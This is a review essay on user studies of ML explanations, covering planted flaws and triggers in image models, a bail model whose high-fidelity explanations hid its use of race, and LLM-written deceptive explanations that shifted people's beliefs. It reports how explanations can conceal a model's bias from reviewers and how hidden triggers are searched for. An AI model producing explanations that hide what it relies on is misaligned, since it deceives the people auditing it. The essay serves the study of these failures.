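In theory, explanations can make people's decisions either less or more accurate. *Attribution and Persuasion* (2024) uses an economic model to show that people can sometimes decide more accurately with an AI they cannot interpret, and it considers their incentive to gather more information as one possible reason. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) sets out formally how explanations can help people who misread the evidence or choose poorly among their options. If people are always boundedly rational, as Kaur and colleagues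 hold, bounded rationality alone can't explain why tools hurt in one study and help in another. Researchers would also have to specify which shortcuts a tool encourages and when those shortcuts fail.

The questions may also have disadvantaged tool users. The researchers wrote the tempting wrong answers, drawing on what practitioners had said in pilot studies, and they acknowledge that their assumptions about income influenced the choices. A wrong answer that looks right on a chart mostly tempts people who can see the chart. Participants without a tool saw such a chart only if they opened the hint or made a similar plot.

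Recruitment is another concern. People qualified by rating their own experience at 2 or more on a scale from 0 to 7, and they received a $25 gift card. The researchers provided hints partly because they feared that people without a tool would give up, but the paper reports only the final group sizes and not how many people quit each group. If less committed participants dropped out of the hardest version and stayed in the easier ones, accuracy would differ between the groups even if the tools had no effect.

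A later recruitment problem illustrates this worry. When Naqvi and colleagues first recruited data scientists through public forums, they received 400 responses with high scores on a test of AI knowledge. Interviews showed that most of these recruits knew much less than expected from their scores and were using generative AI during the study. The team discarded that round and recruited again through universities, professional groups and trusted contacts. The 2024 participants did their task before January 2023, when using generative AI for help was less common, but the researchers had advertised in similar places and relied on participants' ratings of their own experience.

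No direct replication appears to have been published. The closest study is a trial that Bauer and colleagues (2025) registered as *No, this is not how it's supposed to be*. They planned to have up to 200 professional developers build models of German apartment prices over ten days, with prizes for the best predictions. Half would have a SHAP dashboard, and half of each group would see the features' real names while the others saw masked ones. The researchers worried about a different harm, that developers would reject a good model because its explanation contradicted their expectations. With more time and a reason to do well, the developers would also have less reason to stop at the first plausible answer. The registry entry lists no results.

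## Looking for an unknown flaw with heatmaps and other explanations

The questions in both of Kaur and colleagues' studies pointed people to particular features and cases. Someone who checks a model before release gets no such help and may not know whether it has a flaw. To study that situation, researchers have planted flaws in image models and asked people to use heatmaps and other explanation tools to judge the models or name the flaw.

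### Dogs and their backgrounds

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company selling models that identify dog breeds. They recruited participants through a university mailing list, and more than 80% reported some experience with machine learning. Participants saw each dog photograph with the model's label and heatmaps from one of three methods: plain gradients, SmoothGrad (an average of gradients over noisy copies of the image) or Integrated Gradients (a sum of gradients as the image fades in from black). Participants then rated from 1 to 5 whether the model was ready to sell, and gave a reason.

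The planted flaw was a link between breed and scenery. In the training photographs, every beagle stood in a canyon, every pug on a highway and every Great Pyrenees in snow, so the model could learn the scenery instead of the dog. The test photographs had the same backgrounds, so a model that had learned only the scenery could still get the breed right. Other faulty models, such as those trained on random labels, got breeds visibly wrong.

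| Average rating (1 to 5) | Gradients | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound model | 3.88 | 3.77 | 2.81 |
| Model that relied on backgrounds | 2.35 | 1.98 | 3.05 |

With gradient and SmoothGrad maps, people were much less willing to sell the flawed model than the sound one. With Integrated Gradients maps, they rated the flawed model slightly higher, so those maps did not help them tell the two apart.

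The paper concludes that people relied mainly on the model's labels and not on the heatmaps. That is true of the models that made visible errors. Participants gave the model trained on random labels a median rating of 1 or 2 and overwhelmingly cited its wrong answers. But most people who judged the background model said the heatmap had not highlighted the part of the image they expected. So they used the explanation when the labels revealed no flaw, but it left them unsure, and some still recommended the model.

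No group worked without heatmaps, so the study can't show how much of the participants' doubt came from the heatmaps. A pug pasted onto a highway may look suspicious even without one. Most people can also check a dog's breed by eye, and the researchers note that participants might rely less on the labels in a field they don't know.

In a separate test, a model told birds from dogs by their backgrounds, and the heatmaps did emphasise the background. They were no help with a different flaw, in which 10% of the training images had the wrong label. The heatmap of a mislabelled image looked much the same whether the model had learned the right label or the wrong one.

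### With and without a warning

Two years later, *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) added a no-tool control. Its 200 participants also judged dog-breed models. About half had trained a model before, but only 51 were machine-learning researchers or practitioners. The team warned only a randomly chosen group about possible spurious signals, which are features of the training images that correlate with a label but have no real connection to it.

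The explanations were SmoothGrad heatmaps, TCAV scores, and rankings of the training images that most influenced an output. TCAV scores measure how strongly a label depends on a concept that the user defines with example images. People in the control condition saw only the model's predictions.

| Median rating (1 to 5) | Sound model, no warning | Flawed model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Flawed model, warning |
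|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad heatmaps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The only group that rejected the flawed model had been warned and was using TCAV. The paper treats this as a failure of the explanations. They did fail as a way of finding the flaw, but they did not make people more accepting of the model. Unwarned people gave the flawed model a median rating of 4 when they saw only its predictions and 3 with any of the explanations. For the training-image rankings, the lower rating probably reflected general caution, since the sound model also got a 3. With heatmaps and TCAV scores, people rated the flawed model lower than the sound one, but a median of 3 expresses doubt that would be unlikely to stop a release.

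The team also examined the explanations without human participants, using three planted flaws: reliance on a hospital tag, on a pattern of stripes and on a blurred background. Similar flaws occur in practice, and the paper cites a hip-fracture detection model that relied on the type of scanner. One of the team's models estimated children's stage of development from hand X-rays. When it depended on the tag, its heatmaps scored 0.65 to 0.81 for similarity to an ideal map of the tag, where 1 means identical. But heatmaps of a sound model on the same tagged X-rays scored 0.46 to 0.61, so a highlighted tag is weak evidence that a model depends on it. For the blurred background, the flawed model's heatmaps scored at most 0.21, so even someone who suspected the blur could not have confirmed it from them.

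To imitate the search for an unknown flaw, the researchers compared heatmaps from flawed and sound models on X-rays that had no tag. For three of the four heatmap methods, the similarity was only 0.35 to 0.39, which is weak by the paper's own rule of thumb. The maps therefore did differ, which seems to conflict with the paper's conclusion that they give no sign of the flaw. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes that conclusion, arguing that some post hoc explanations may be effective against unknown spurious correlations, and proposes a score for comparing how well different types of explanation detect them. However, both papers compare flawed models with sound ones, and a reviewer usually has no sound version of the model for comparison.

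### Why a named flaw is easier to find

Suppose a model sorts photographs into horses and cows. Most of the horse pictures in its training data came from one agency, which prints a watermark in the bottom left corner. The model has learned to answer "horse" whenever the watermark is present.

A reviewer who suspects the watermark can test for it directly. She takes 100 cow photographs that have no watermark and that the model labels "cow", pastes the watermark onto each, and runs the model again. Adebayo and colleagues call the result the spurious score:

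spurious score = images that switch to "horse" / images tested

If 90 photographs switch, the score is 0.90. The 2022 study counted a model as flawed above 0.85 and as sound below 0.1. The reviewer can calculate this score without an explanation tool, and it is much better evidence than a bright corner in a heatmap.

A reviewer who suspects nothing has to get through several steps before she can run that test.

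1. She has to look at a photograph with the watermark. If 2% of her test photographs have one and she inspects 20 heatmaps, the chance that she sees no watermark at all is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%.
2. She has to request the heatmap for the label "horse", because that is the label the watermark supports.
3. She has to notice the bright corner among the bright patches on legs, grass and sky, and not dismiss it as noise.
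4. She has to work out what the corner means. It may also contain grass, a shadow and the edge of the frame.

*Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021) stresses the first of these steps, because tools that explain one output at a time can reveal a bug only if people inspect the right outputs.

Other kinds of explanation don't solve this problem either. A TCAV user has to think of watermarks before collecting examples of them. In the 2022 experiments, scores for ordinary concepts, such as the wrist, looked alike in flawed and sound models. A ranking of training images exposes the watermark only if the reviewer starts from a watermarked photograph. The team also tried software that proposes concepts by cutting images into segments. The software isolated the hospital tag in only 25% of examples and was ineffective for the stripes and the blur.

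Examining the model's errors may not help either, because the watermark leads it to the right answer on the agency's horses. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2026) accepts that such explanations may not reliably detect spurious correlations, but argues that they can still help clinicians tell correct outputs from incorrect ones. That is a good reason to use them on individual patients, but a reviewer could correctly judge the model's output on every photograph from the agency and never find out about the watermark.

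### Picking a trigger from a list

A heatmap can reveal a flaw only if it is made from an image that contains the flaw. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) tested tools that don't need such an image. These tools generate images that push a model towards a chosen label, in the hope that a person will recognise what the images have in common. The researchers planted 12 triggers in the model, each a feature that made it give a wrong label. Four were small pasted pictures, such as a smiley, four were visual styles, such as wood grain, and four were everyday objects, such as a fork, which could make the model label an image "cicada".

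The team surveyed 1,000 people, 100 for each of nine tools and 100 who saw the output of all nine. For each trigger, people looked at ten images per tool and chose from eight answers, so random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. The averages by type in the table are calculated from the published rates for single triggers.

| Tool | All triggers | Pasted pictures | Styles | Objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
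| All nine tools together | 49% | 58% | 8% | 81% |
| RFLA-Perturb | 47% | 51% | 12% | 80% |
| RFLA-Gen | 42% | 42% | 13% | 71% |
| SNAFUE | 39% | 29% | 10% | 77% |
| Feature visualization, output neuron (CPPN) | 37% | 62% | 6% | 45% |
| Adversarial patch | 30% | 48% | 18% | 25% |
| Feature visualization, inner neurons (CPPN) | 24% | 29% | 10% | 33% |
| TABOR | 18% | 20% | 27% | 9% |
| Feature visualization, output neuron (Fourier) | 12% | 12% | 13% | 11% |
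| Feature visualization, inner neurons (Fourier) | 12% | 11% | 18% | 7% |

Feature visualization produces an image that strongly activates a given neuron, and CPPN and Fourier are two ways of producing it. The two RFLA tools and the adversarial patch generate patches that change the model's answer, while SNAFUE selects natural images that do so. TABOR is a security tool for recovering triggers.

People did well on objects when they had the better tools, but hardly better than chance on styles. The averages also hide very uneven results. With RFLA-Perturb, 98% of people identified the fork. With the closely related RFLA-Gen, only 1% did, far fewer than if they had guessed, so the images must have resembled one of the wrong answers. Almost anyone relying on that tool alone would have blamed the wrong object. The survey did not measure confidence, so we don't know whether people were sure of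 their mistake. Misleading output can do harm, though. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports an experiment in which uninformative explanations made people worse at predicting a classifier's decisions.

The 49% is also a generous estimate of how well these tools work for someone who doesn't suspect a flaw. The correct trigger was always among the eight options, so participants could recognise a trigger such as a fork without having to think of it themselves. Casper and colleagues add that models tend to learn planted triggers strongly, which may make them easier to find than natural flaws. However, the participants were members of the public, and specialists might have done better.

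In a separate test without human participants, the team measured how well the maps from 16 heatmap methods matched the location of a trigger pasted into images. Only occlusion, which covers parts of the image and records how the output changes, consistently beat a simple edge detector.

*The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) reports on a contest with the same model. One entry, an improved version of RFLA-Gen, set a new record on the multiple-choice test, but styles remained very hard to identify. Entrants also had to name four secret triggers without a list of answers, although they knew that each was a natural object and which label it produced. Two of the five entries named all four, two named three and one named a single trigger. Both entries that named all four had compared the flawed model with one that had no planted triggers.

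### Automated searches since 2025

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated the comparison of warned and unwarned people on a newer model. In the user study for *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025), for example, the researchers told participants about a wolf detector that relied on snow before asking them to mark irrelevant concepts. Crowdsourced experiments on biased models offer the clearest sign of progress with human readers. *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (2025) found that people trusted a model less when its explanation charts gave more explicit information. People who understood the model better also trusted it less, apparently because they noticed the bias.

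Most recent work automates the search. In 2023, Casper and colleagues tried replacing their human participants with an image-and-text model, but it did worse than the people. Newer systems do much better. The AI agent in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) proposes what a vision model might depend on, runs experiments, and revises its hypothesis when the results contradict it. It found previously unreported dependencies in widely available models. *Black Sheep in the Herd* (2025) compared an automatic search for spurious attributes with human labelling by removing the attributes each had found and measuring accuracy on unfamiliar data. The automatic search did at least as well as the human labelling.

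Similar methods now cover other kinds of model. *SpurLens* (2025) measures how much multimodal language models depend on incidental cues in images. Its estimates for 20 types of object had a correlation of 0.988 with estimates based on human labels. This supports its measurements of cues already on its list, but doesn't show whether it can find new ones. Safety teams have also audited language models with planted flaws.

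Some of these systems still begin with ordinary explanations. Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026), in *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts*, extracted the stretches of sound that best explained a classifier's decisions, had audio models describe them in words, and used a language model to find recurring concepts in the descriptions. On datasets in which the team controlled the spurious correlations, this reliably exposed shortcuts such as using laughter to detect applause. The software does the steps at which the horse reviewer was likely to fail, and names a possible shortcut that she can test directly.

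Deciding whether a suspected flaw is real can still require knowledge of the subject. *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) automates part of that judgment for image models by flagging features that a model relies on but that rarely appear with the object in unbiased data. The method requires unbiased data, which a hospital that puts its tag on every X-ray may not have.

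## Misleading explanations that made a biased bail model look acceptable

In the horse example, the reviewer missed the watermark because she did not suspect it, but a reader who knows which flaw to worry about can also miss it if the explanation leaves it out. In an experiment published in 2020, Lakkaraju and Bastani trained a model to predict whether a defendant released on bail would flee or commit another crime, and made sure it relied on race and gender. They then asked law students whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it. Almost none of the students who read the model's actual rules said yes, while most of those who read an explanation that omitted race and gender did.

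### What the students wanted and what they saw

The researchers recruited 47 law students. Sixteen said they knew bail decisions in depth, and the other 31 had at least some familiarity with them. The data covered about 32,000 defendants from several US state courts between 1990 and 2009, with 37 features for each, including age, race, housing, current charge and criminal record.

The students marked which of the 37 features a bail model should use and which it should leave out. Race and gender topped the list to leave out, while earlier spells in jail and earlier failures to appear in court topped the list to use. The researchers then built a model that used features the students wanted left out and left out features they wanted used. The model was a short, readable list of if-then rules, one of which labelled a Black man risky if he did not pay rent. It was correct in about 83% of cases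 held back from training.

Forty-one of the students took part in the main experiment. The researchers randomly assigned each student to see either the model's own rules or one of three explanations, which were also lists of if-then rules. Each explanation matched the model's predictions in at least 97% of cases, so differences in fidelity could hardly explain differences in trust. The researchers also told everyone beforehand that the explanations showed correlations, not causes.

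The paper reports only percentages for the four groups. The counts below fit those percentages best, although they add up to 40 people instead of 41. The last column gives 95% confidence intervals calculated from those counts.

| What students read | Race and gender shown? | Approved features shown? | Fidelity | Trusted the model | Likely count | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own rules | Yes | No | 100% | 9.1% | 1 of 11 | 0–41% |
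| Explanation | Yes | Yes | 98.9% | 10% | 1 of 10 | 0–45% |
| Explanation | No | No | 97.3% | 70% | 7 of 10 | 35–93% |
| Explanation | No | Yes | 98.2% | 88% | 8 of 9 | 52–100% |

Whether students found the model acceptable depended almost entirely on whether the explanation showed race and gender. Showing the approved features alongside race and gender did not make the model acceptable to them, and the reasons they wrote down also mostly concerned race and gender.

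The students had a sensible rule, to reject any model that uses race, but two of the explanations didn't show that the model used it. Their firm views on this may explain why the result is much clearer than in the 2020 survey of data scientists, where rearranging the feature names in plots had no detectable effect on willingness to deploy. Few data scientists would object as strongly to, say, marital status being the top predictor of income.

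The students who said yes were wrong about what the model depended on, but the experiment did not measure overreliance, because nobody decided a bail case. The group that read the real rules shows what students thought of the model when they knew how it worked, which few experiments measure. But no group judged the model without seeing any rules, so we don't know how many students would have trusted it based on, for example, its accuracy alone. The misleading explanations may have raised trust above that level or only failed to lower it.

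### Perfect fidelity with the wrong feature

It is tempting to blame the missing 2% or 3% of fidelity, but Lakkaraju and Bastani proved that even a perfect score would not have prevented the problem. In their simplest proof, every defendant has two scores, x₁ and x₂. Students approve of using x₁ and want x₂ left out. The scores follow a bell curve centred on zero, and they are always equal to each other. The model B and the explanation E are

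B: risky if x₂ ≥ 0

E: risky if x₁ ≥ 0

A defendant who scores 0.7 on both is risky according to B and E, and one who scores −0.4 on both is not risky according to either. Since x₁ = x₂ for everybody, the two never disagree:

L(E, B) = P(B and E give different labels) = 0, so fidelity = 1 − 0 = 1

The explanation has a perfect score even though it includes only the approved feature and the model uses only the prohibited one. More data of the same kind would not reveal this difference, because the explanation and the model would give each defendant the same score.

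While the scores are equal, a model that used x₁ would treat every defendant the same way as this one does. But if a court in another county adopts the model and the scores differ there, its decisions will depend on x₂, and the explanation will be wrong about exactly the cases in which the choice of feature matters. Many people would also object to a model that uses race even if race never changed an outcome.

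A reviewer who can run the model could expose the substitution in this example by changing x₂ while keeping x₁ fixed and checking whether the label changes. This is the same kind of test as pasting the watermark onto photographs of cows. The students could not run this test because they had only a page of rules.

Real features are never perfectly correlated, so how much of this carries over? For two bell-curve scores with correlation ρ, a standard result gives

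fidelity = 1 − arccos(ρ)/π

A correlation of 0.9, which is very high for social data, gives a fidelity of only about 86%. Reaching 98.2% would take a correlation of about 0.998. It is hard to imagine a single item in a bail file that tracks race so closely. But an explanation can combine many features, and the paper's second theorem covers that case:

L(E₊, B) ≤ L(E, B) + 2ε_R + ε_A

Here E is the best explanation of any kind, and E₊ is the best one that includes the approved features and leaves out the prohibited ones. ε_R is how often the best acceptable model disagrees with B, and ε_A is the extra disagreement that comes from restricting an explanation of that acceptable model to acceptable features. If the three quantities on the right were 0.5%, 0.5% and 0.3%, E₊ would disagree with the model on at most 1.8% of cases, so its fidelity would be at least 98.2%. The theorem therefore requires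 the permitted features, taken together, to reproduce the model's predictions nearly as well, even if no single feature is a perfect stand-in for race.

High fidelity can also be easy to achieve. If a model labels only 5% of defendants risky, an explanation that labels nobody risky has a fidelity of 95%. A small average error may also matter a great deal to the people it affects. The researchers tested on a quarter of their data, about 8,000 defendants, so a disagreement rate of 1.8% means roughly 144 people, and the average doesn't show whether most of them were Black.

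*Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2020) showed that a developer can also build a model whose SHAP output hides its bias.

### About ten people per group

The paper's headline figure is that students were 9.8 times more likely to trust the model after reading the most misleading explanation (8 of 9) than after reading its real rules (1 of 11). That ratio depends heavily on the one student who trusted the model after reading its real rules. If two of the 11 had done so, the ratio would have been 4.9.

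The difference is much more certain than the ratio. Probably 2 of the 21 students who saw race and gender trusted the model, compared with 15 of the 19 who did not see them. That is a gap of 69 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about 40 to 84. The difference between 70% and 88%, however, could easily be due to chance. The researchers' suggestion that seeing the approved features added some trust is reasonable but unproven.

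The study measured trust with a single yes-or-no question, which doesn't show how sure the students were, or whether those who said yes would have wanted further tests before a court used the model. The question also described the explanation as "generated by state-of-the-art ML", which may have raised trust in every group. Since all the students read that phrase, it can't account for the differences between groups.

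The first survey could also have influenced the second. Participants had already picked out unacceptable features from a list, which may have encouraged them to judge the model by checking for those names. Someone who hadn't taken the first survey might have asked about error rates or how the model treated different groups. The participants were also students, whose answers had no consequences for any defendant. A judge would have handled real cases and might know that housing or employment can stand in for race, but a judge with a full docket might read the rules less carefully. The experiment doesn't show which of these would matter more.

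### When students could ask questions

In a small follow-up, six of the 47 students could query the model through an interactive explanation tool, for example by asking how it made predictions for defendants of different races. Only one of the six trusted the model.

This is encouraging, but with a result of one person in six, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to 64%. The test also favoured interactivity, because the tool gave accurate answers and the students had an obvious first question, having already named race and gender as the features to avoid. The dashboard users in the 2024 experiment with machine-learning practitioners did not have that advantage, and their interactive tools did not help. If both results hold, asking questions helps mainly when people know what to ask. It would also help less if the organisation selling the model decided which questions the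 tool could answer.

### Accurate information can mislead too

An explanation can make a biased model look fair without naming the wrong features. Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026), in *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, used only accurate information. Their model used only race and gender to predict whether law graduates would pass the bar exam. It predicted that Black men would fail and everyone else would pass. It was right 93.7% of the time, but predicting that everyone would pass would have been right 94.8% of the time.

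The 83 participants, recruited online, each judged eight candidates. All of them saw the candidate's profile, the model's prediction and a note on who had developed the model. One group also saw accuracy statistics, and another saw those statistics plus charts of the candidate's scores and short profiles of similar past candidates. None of this information showed that the model ignored grades and test scores.

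People who saw everything followed the model's wrong predictions 89.3% of the time, compared with 75.3% in the other two groups. Seeing everything therefore increased overreliance, and it also raised stated trust. In the group with the least information, 12 of 28 people mentioned a possible problem with race or gender, more than in either of the other groups. Nobody in any group fully worked out what the model was using.

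Correll and colleagues deliberately used an extreme case, and their participants were not experts. But their result makes it harder to treat the problem in the bail study as one of dishonesty. A vendor could unintentionally produce a similar effect by filling a screen with true but irrelevant charts.

Readers also seem poor at noticing when someone has altered an explanation. In *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024), Li and Yin gave online participants the same AI recommendations with either ordinary or altered explanations. The participants did four tasks: estimating incomes, predicting reoffending, and spotting biased or toxic text. Those who saw altered explanations made clearly less fair decisions on three tasks, by one of two measures, and the evidence was weaker on the fourth. Yet they rated the altered explanations about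 as transparent, useful and trustworthy as the ordinary ones. When the researchers altered explanations to help people instead, accuracy improved on three of the four tasks, and again the ratings hardly changed.

However, further experiments in *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* confirmed that clearer charts of a biased model lower people's trust in it by making the bias easier to see. This fits the bail study, in which students rejected the model as soon as they saw the problem in the rules. The experiments also found that changing only a chart's design could make people see less bias and trust the model more, even when they still understood it well.

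Noticing a bias may not be enough to prevent unfair decisions, either. In *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023), explanations helped people recognise that a model was unfair when it used gender directly, but their own decisions then treated men and women less equally. Explanations also made decisions less equal when the model used a feature correlated with gender. Overall, decisions became more accurate. The paper suggests that explanations may help people rationalise a model's unfair predictions. The law students only had to say whether they would deploy the model, so it is unclear whether those who spotted the bias would have resisted it in individual cases.

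### Language-model explanations of wrong answers

Newer studies often test a different kind of explanation, in which a language model writes a few sentences to justify an answer. These sentences may have no connection with how any model reached the answer. Readers judge an argument about the world, whereas the law students judged a description of a model. Plausible text can win trust in both cases, but someone with enough knowledge can check an argument about the world without access to the model.

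In *When AI Persuades* (February 2026), Fan, Zhang and Yuan showed each of 205 people 40 exam-style questions, each with an AI's answer and a written explanation. Ten of the answers were right and 30 were wrong. Participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 7 and gave their main reason for the rating.

| Ratings included | Wrong answers | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| All ratings | 4.38 | 4.75 |
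| Mainly based on the explanation | 4.53 | 4.59 |
| Mainly based on prior knowledge | 4.47 | 5.76 |

Across all ratings, there was a clear gap between trust in right and wrong answers, but it was small for a seven-point scale. The paper emphasises that trust was nearly identical, which is true only of the roughly 65% of ratings that people based mainly on the explanation. Looking only at those ratings is a little unfair to the readers. It leaves out many of the mistakes they caught, because someone who catches a mistake will often credit their own knowledge.

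Question difficulty mattered more. On easy questions, people's trust ratings averaged 3.69 for wrong answers and 4.98 for right ones. On hard questions, they trusted wrong answers slightly more than right ones. They also trusted wrong answers more in biology and health, but much less in law and the social sciences, where ratings averaged 3.92 for wrong answers and 5.04 for right ones. The 35 participants with a master's degree distinguished right answers from wrong ones a little better than average, but still gave wrong answers an average trust rating of 4.38.

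Participants often failed to tell wrong answers from right ones, but all of them saw explanations, so the study can't show that the explanations raised trust in wrong answers. Fan and colleagues also measured stated trust, not what people would do with an answer, and they note that trained professionals might respond differently.

*Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) did include a comparison without explanations. The 589 participants rated the truth of 20 headlines on a five-point scale, saw an AI's verdict on each, and could then change their rating. Some saw only a label of true or false, while others also saw an explanation written by GPT-3, an early language model.

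A wrong label raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points, and adding a deceptive explanation raised it by another 0.32. For true headlines, a wrong label lowered belief by 1.72 points, and adding a deceptive explanation lowered it by another 0.72. These results are better evidence of harm than those of Fan and colleagues because they separate the effect of the explanation from the effect of the wrong label.

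Danry and colleagues also found that deceptive explanations changed beliefs more than honest ones did. That comparison is weaker because the researchers had not planned it in advance, and because honest feedback has less room to change the mind of someone who is already right.

People believed false headlines 0.35 points less when the explanation did not logically support the verdict than when it did, but there was no clear difference for true headlines. With deceptive explanations, people who rated their own knowledge of a topic higher believed false headlines slightly more. Because these were self-ratings, the finding applies to people who consider themselves well informed, who may not be experts.

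A smaller study found no such harm to people's choices. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2023) asked 80 people whether songs from past Eurovision Song Contests had come first or last. Participants chose first and then saw the answer of a supposed AI that was right only half the time. Half of them also read invented reasons for each AI answer. Seven of those 40 switched to the AI's answer at least once, compared with 10 of the 40 who saw only the answer. A difference of three people could easily be chance. The group with explanations had also done better before seeing any advice, with 70% of first answers correct against 63%, so they may have had less reason to switch.

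Making people answer first probably kept reliance low, but it can't fully explain the different result, because the participants judging headlines also answered first. Those participants could move a slider by a fraction of a point, while the Eurovision participants had to reverse their choice. People may also hold an opinion of a song more firmly than a guess about an unfamiliar news story.

The Eurovision participants' statements about the AI did not match their behavior. On a trust scale from −2 to 2, the median was −0.22 with invented reasons and −0.55 without them, although only 31 people filled in that questionnaire. Most of those who commented on the reasons found them at least somewhat plausible. Nobody pointed out that some of the reasons mentioned the singer's delivery, which the AI could not have known about because it supposedly had only the artist, the country and the lyrics.

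## Clinicians shown explanations of biased and unsafe medical models

Unlike the people who judged headlines and songs, hospital clinicians have a great deal of expertise to check an AI's answer against. The US Food and Drug Administration has counted on that expertise, asking developers of medical AI to make a model's logic as transparent as possible so that clinicians can review it. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether explanations help clinicians when the model is biased. It found no clear benefit from the explanations and no sign of harm.

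### Heatmaps that pointed outside the lungs

The study ran from April 2022 to January 2023 and included 457 physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants from 13 US states. They read short descriptions of hospital patients with acute respiratory failure, in which the lungs can't take in enough oxygen or clear enough carbon dioxide. The clinicians used each patient's symptoms, examination, laboratory results and chest X-ray to judge how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was a cause.

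Clinicians saw two cases without AI, as a baseline, and six with a model's predictions. Three of those six used a standard model and three used a systematically biased one. The researchers randomly assigned 231 clinicians to see only the predictions and 226 to see heatmaps as well, so the first group serves as a control for the effect of the heatmaps.

The University of Michigan's article *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a model that researchers deliberately biased to give patients aged 80 or over a high likelihood of pneumonia. They trained it to predict age and presented its output as a prediction of pneumonia. Its heatmaps highlighted signs of age outside the lungs, such as low bone density. As with some of the planted flaws in image models, the explanations showed evidence of the flaw, and these clinicians knew enough anatomy to recognise it.

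| What clinicians saw | Change from baseline (points) | 95% interval | Resulting accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI (baseline) | – | – | 73.0% |
| Standard model, predictions only | +2.9 | +0.5 to +5.2 | 75.9% |
| Standard model with heatmaps | +4.4 | +2.0 to +6.9 | 77.4% |
| Biased model, predictions only | −11.3 | −15.5 to −7.2 | 61.7% |
| Biased model with heatmaps | −9.1 | −13.2 to −4.9 | 63.9% |

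The biased predictions lowered clinicians' accuracy. Clinicians who also saw heatmaps lost 2.3 points less (95% interval −2.7 to 7.2). The explanations therefore did not prevent the loss, but nothing in the study suggests that they made it worse.

The interval rules out a full recovery of the lost 11.3 points, but it is consistent with a recovery of more than half of them or a further loss of almost three points, so it doesn't prove that the heatmaps were useless. According to MedPath's copy of the trial registration, the researchers had expected heatmaps to help clinicians recover part of their accuracy, which the results neither confirm nor exclude. The paper's conclusion that explanations "did not mitigate this harmful effect" is slightly stronger than the interval supports.

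These estimates also give a rough idea of how much bias it takes to cancel a model's benefits. Suppose a model behaves like the biased one for a share p of patients and like the standard one for the rest. Clinicians who see only predictions break even when

2.9 × (1 − p) = 11.3 × p, so p = 2.9 / 14.2 ≈ 20%

With heatmaps, the same calculation gives 4.4 / 13.5, or about 33%. Heatmaps appear to increase tolerance for bias somewhat, but the increase depends on differences of 1.5 and 2.3 points, which are small for a study whose intervals are about five points wide or more.

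Jabbour and colleagues measured accuracy, so these figures don't show how often clinicians followed a biased prediction. Each clinician also saw only three biased cases, which left little chance to notice a pattern, such as the model giving every very old patient the same diagnosis.

The accuracy figures also don't show why the heatmaps had so little effect. Clinicians may not have looked at them, may have looked without realising what a highlighted collarbone meant, or may have noticed something odd and followed the prediction anyway. Each case would need a different remedy.

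### Where intensive-care doctors looked

Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024), in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, addressed the first possibility by having 19 intensive-care doctors wear eye-tracking glasses. In a hospital simulation room, each doctor assessed six simulated patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A mannequin served as the patient, and a researcher played the nurse.

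For each patient, the doctor prescribed doses of fluid and vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure. A large screen then showed an AI's recommended doses and four explanations, and the doctor confirmed or changed the prescription. Four of the six recommendations were safe, and the other two were deliberately extreme overdoses or underdoses. The researchers wrote the recommendations themselves instead of using a real model.

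The four explanations were

- a sentence on how much better the recommended dose was than the alternatives,
- the predicted effect of dose changes on the patient's risk of dying,
- the five most important features, and
- the three most influential training examples.

Doctors looked at the AI screen more when the advice was unsafe, averaging 962 fixations (moments when the eyes hold still on something) compared with 704 for safe advice. Most of the extra fixations were on the recommendation itself. Fixations on the explanations rose by about a quarter, from an average of 75 with safe advice to 94 with unsafe advice, which was not a clear difference. The researchers calculated afterwards that they had too few participants to detect an effect there, so the study can't establish that doctors ignore explanations when advice is dangerous.

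To measure whether doctors changed their prescriptions, the researchers used

influence = (final dose − first dose) / (advised dose − first dose)

If a doctor first prescribes 100 ml of fluid an hour, sees advice to give 300 and settles on 150, the influence score is 50/200, or 0.25. A score of 0 means ignoring the advice and 1 means adopting it.

The doctors rejected unsafe advice more often than safe advice. Their final vasopressor doses were on average 0.30 micrograms per kilogram per minute away from the unsafe recommendations and only 0.04 away from the safe ones. But their fluid doses were no further from the unsafe advice (155 ml an hour) than from the safe advice (171 ml an hour). The influence scores were not strongly related to how much doctors looked at the screen.

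The experiment can't establish whether explanations changed any of these decisions, because every doctor saw all four explanations and there was no comparison group without them. The explanations for a given patient were also identical whether the advice was safe or unsafe, so nothing in them distinguished a dangerous dose from a sensible one.

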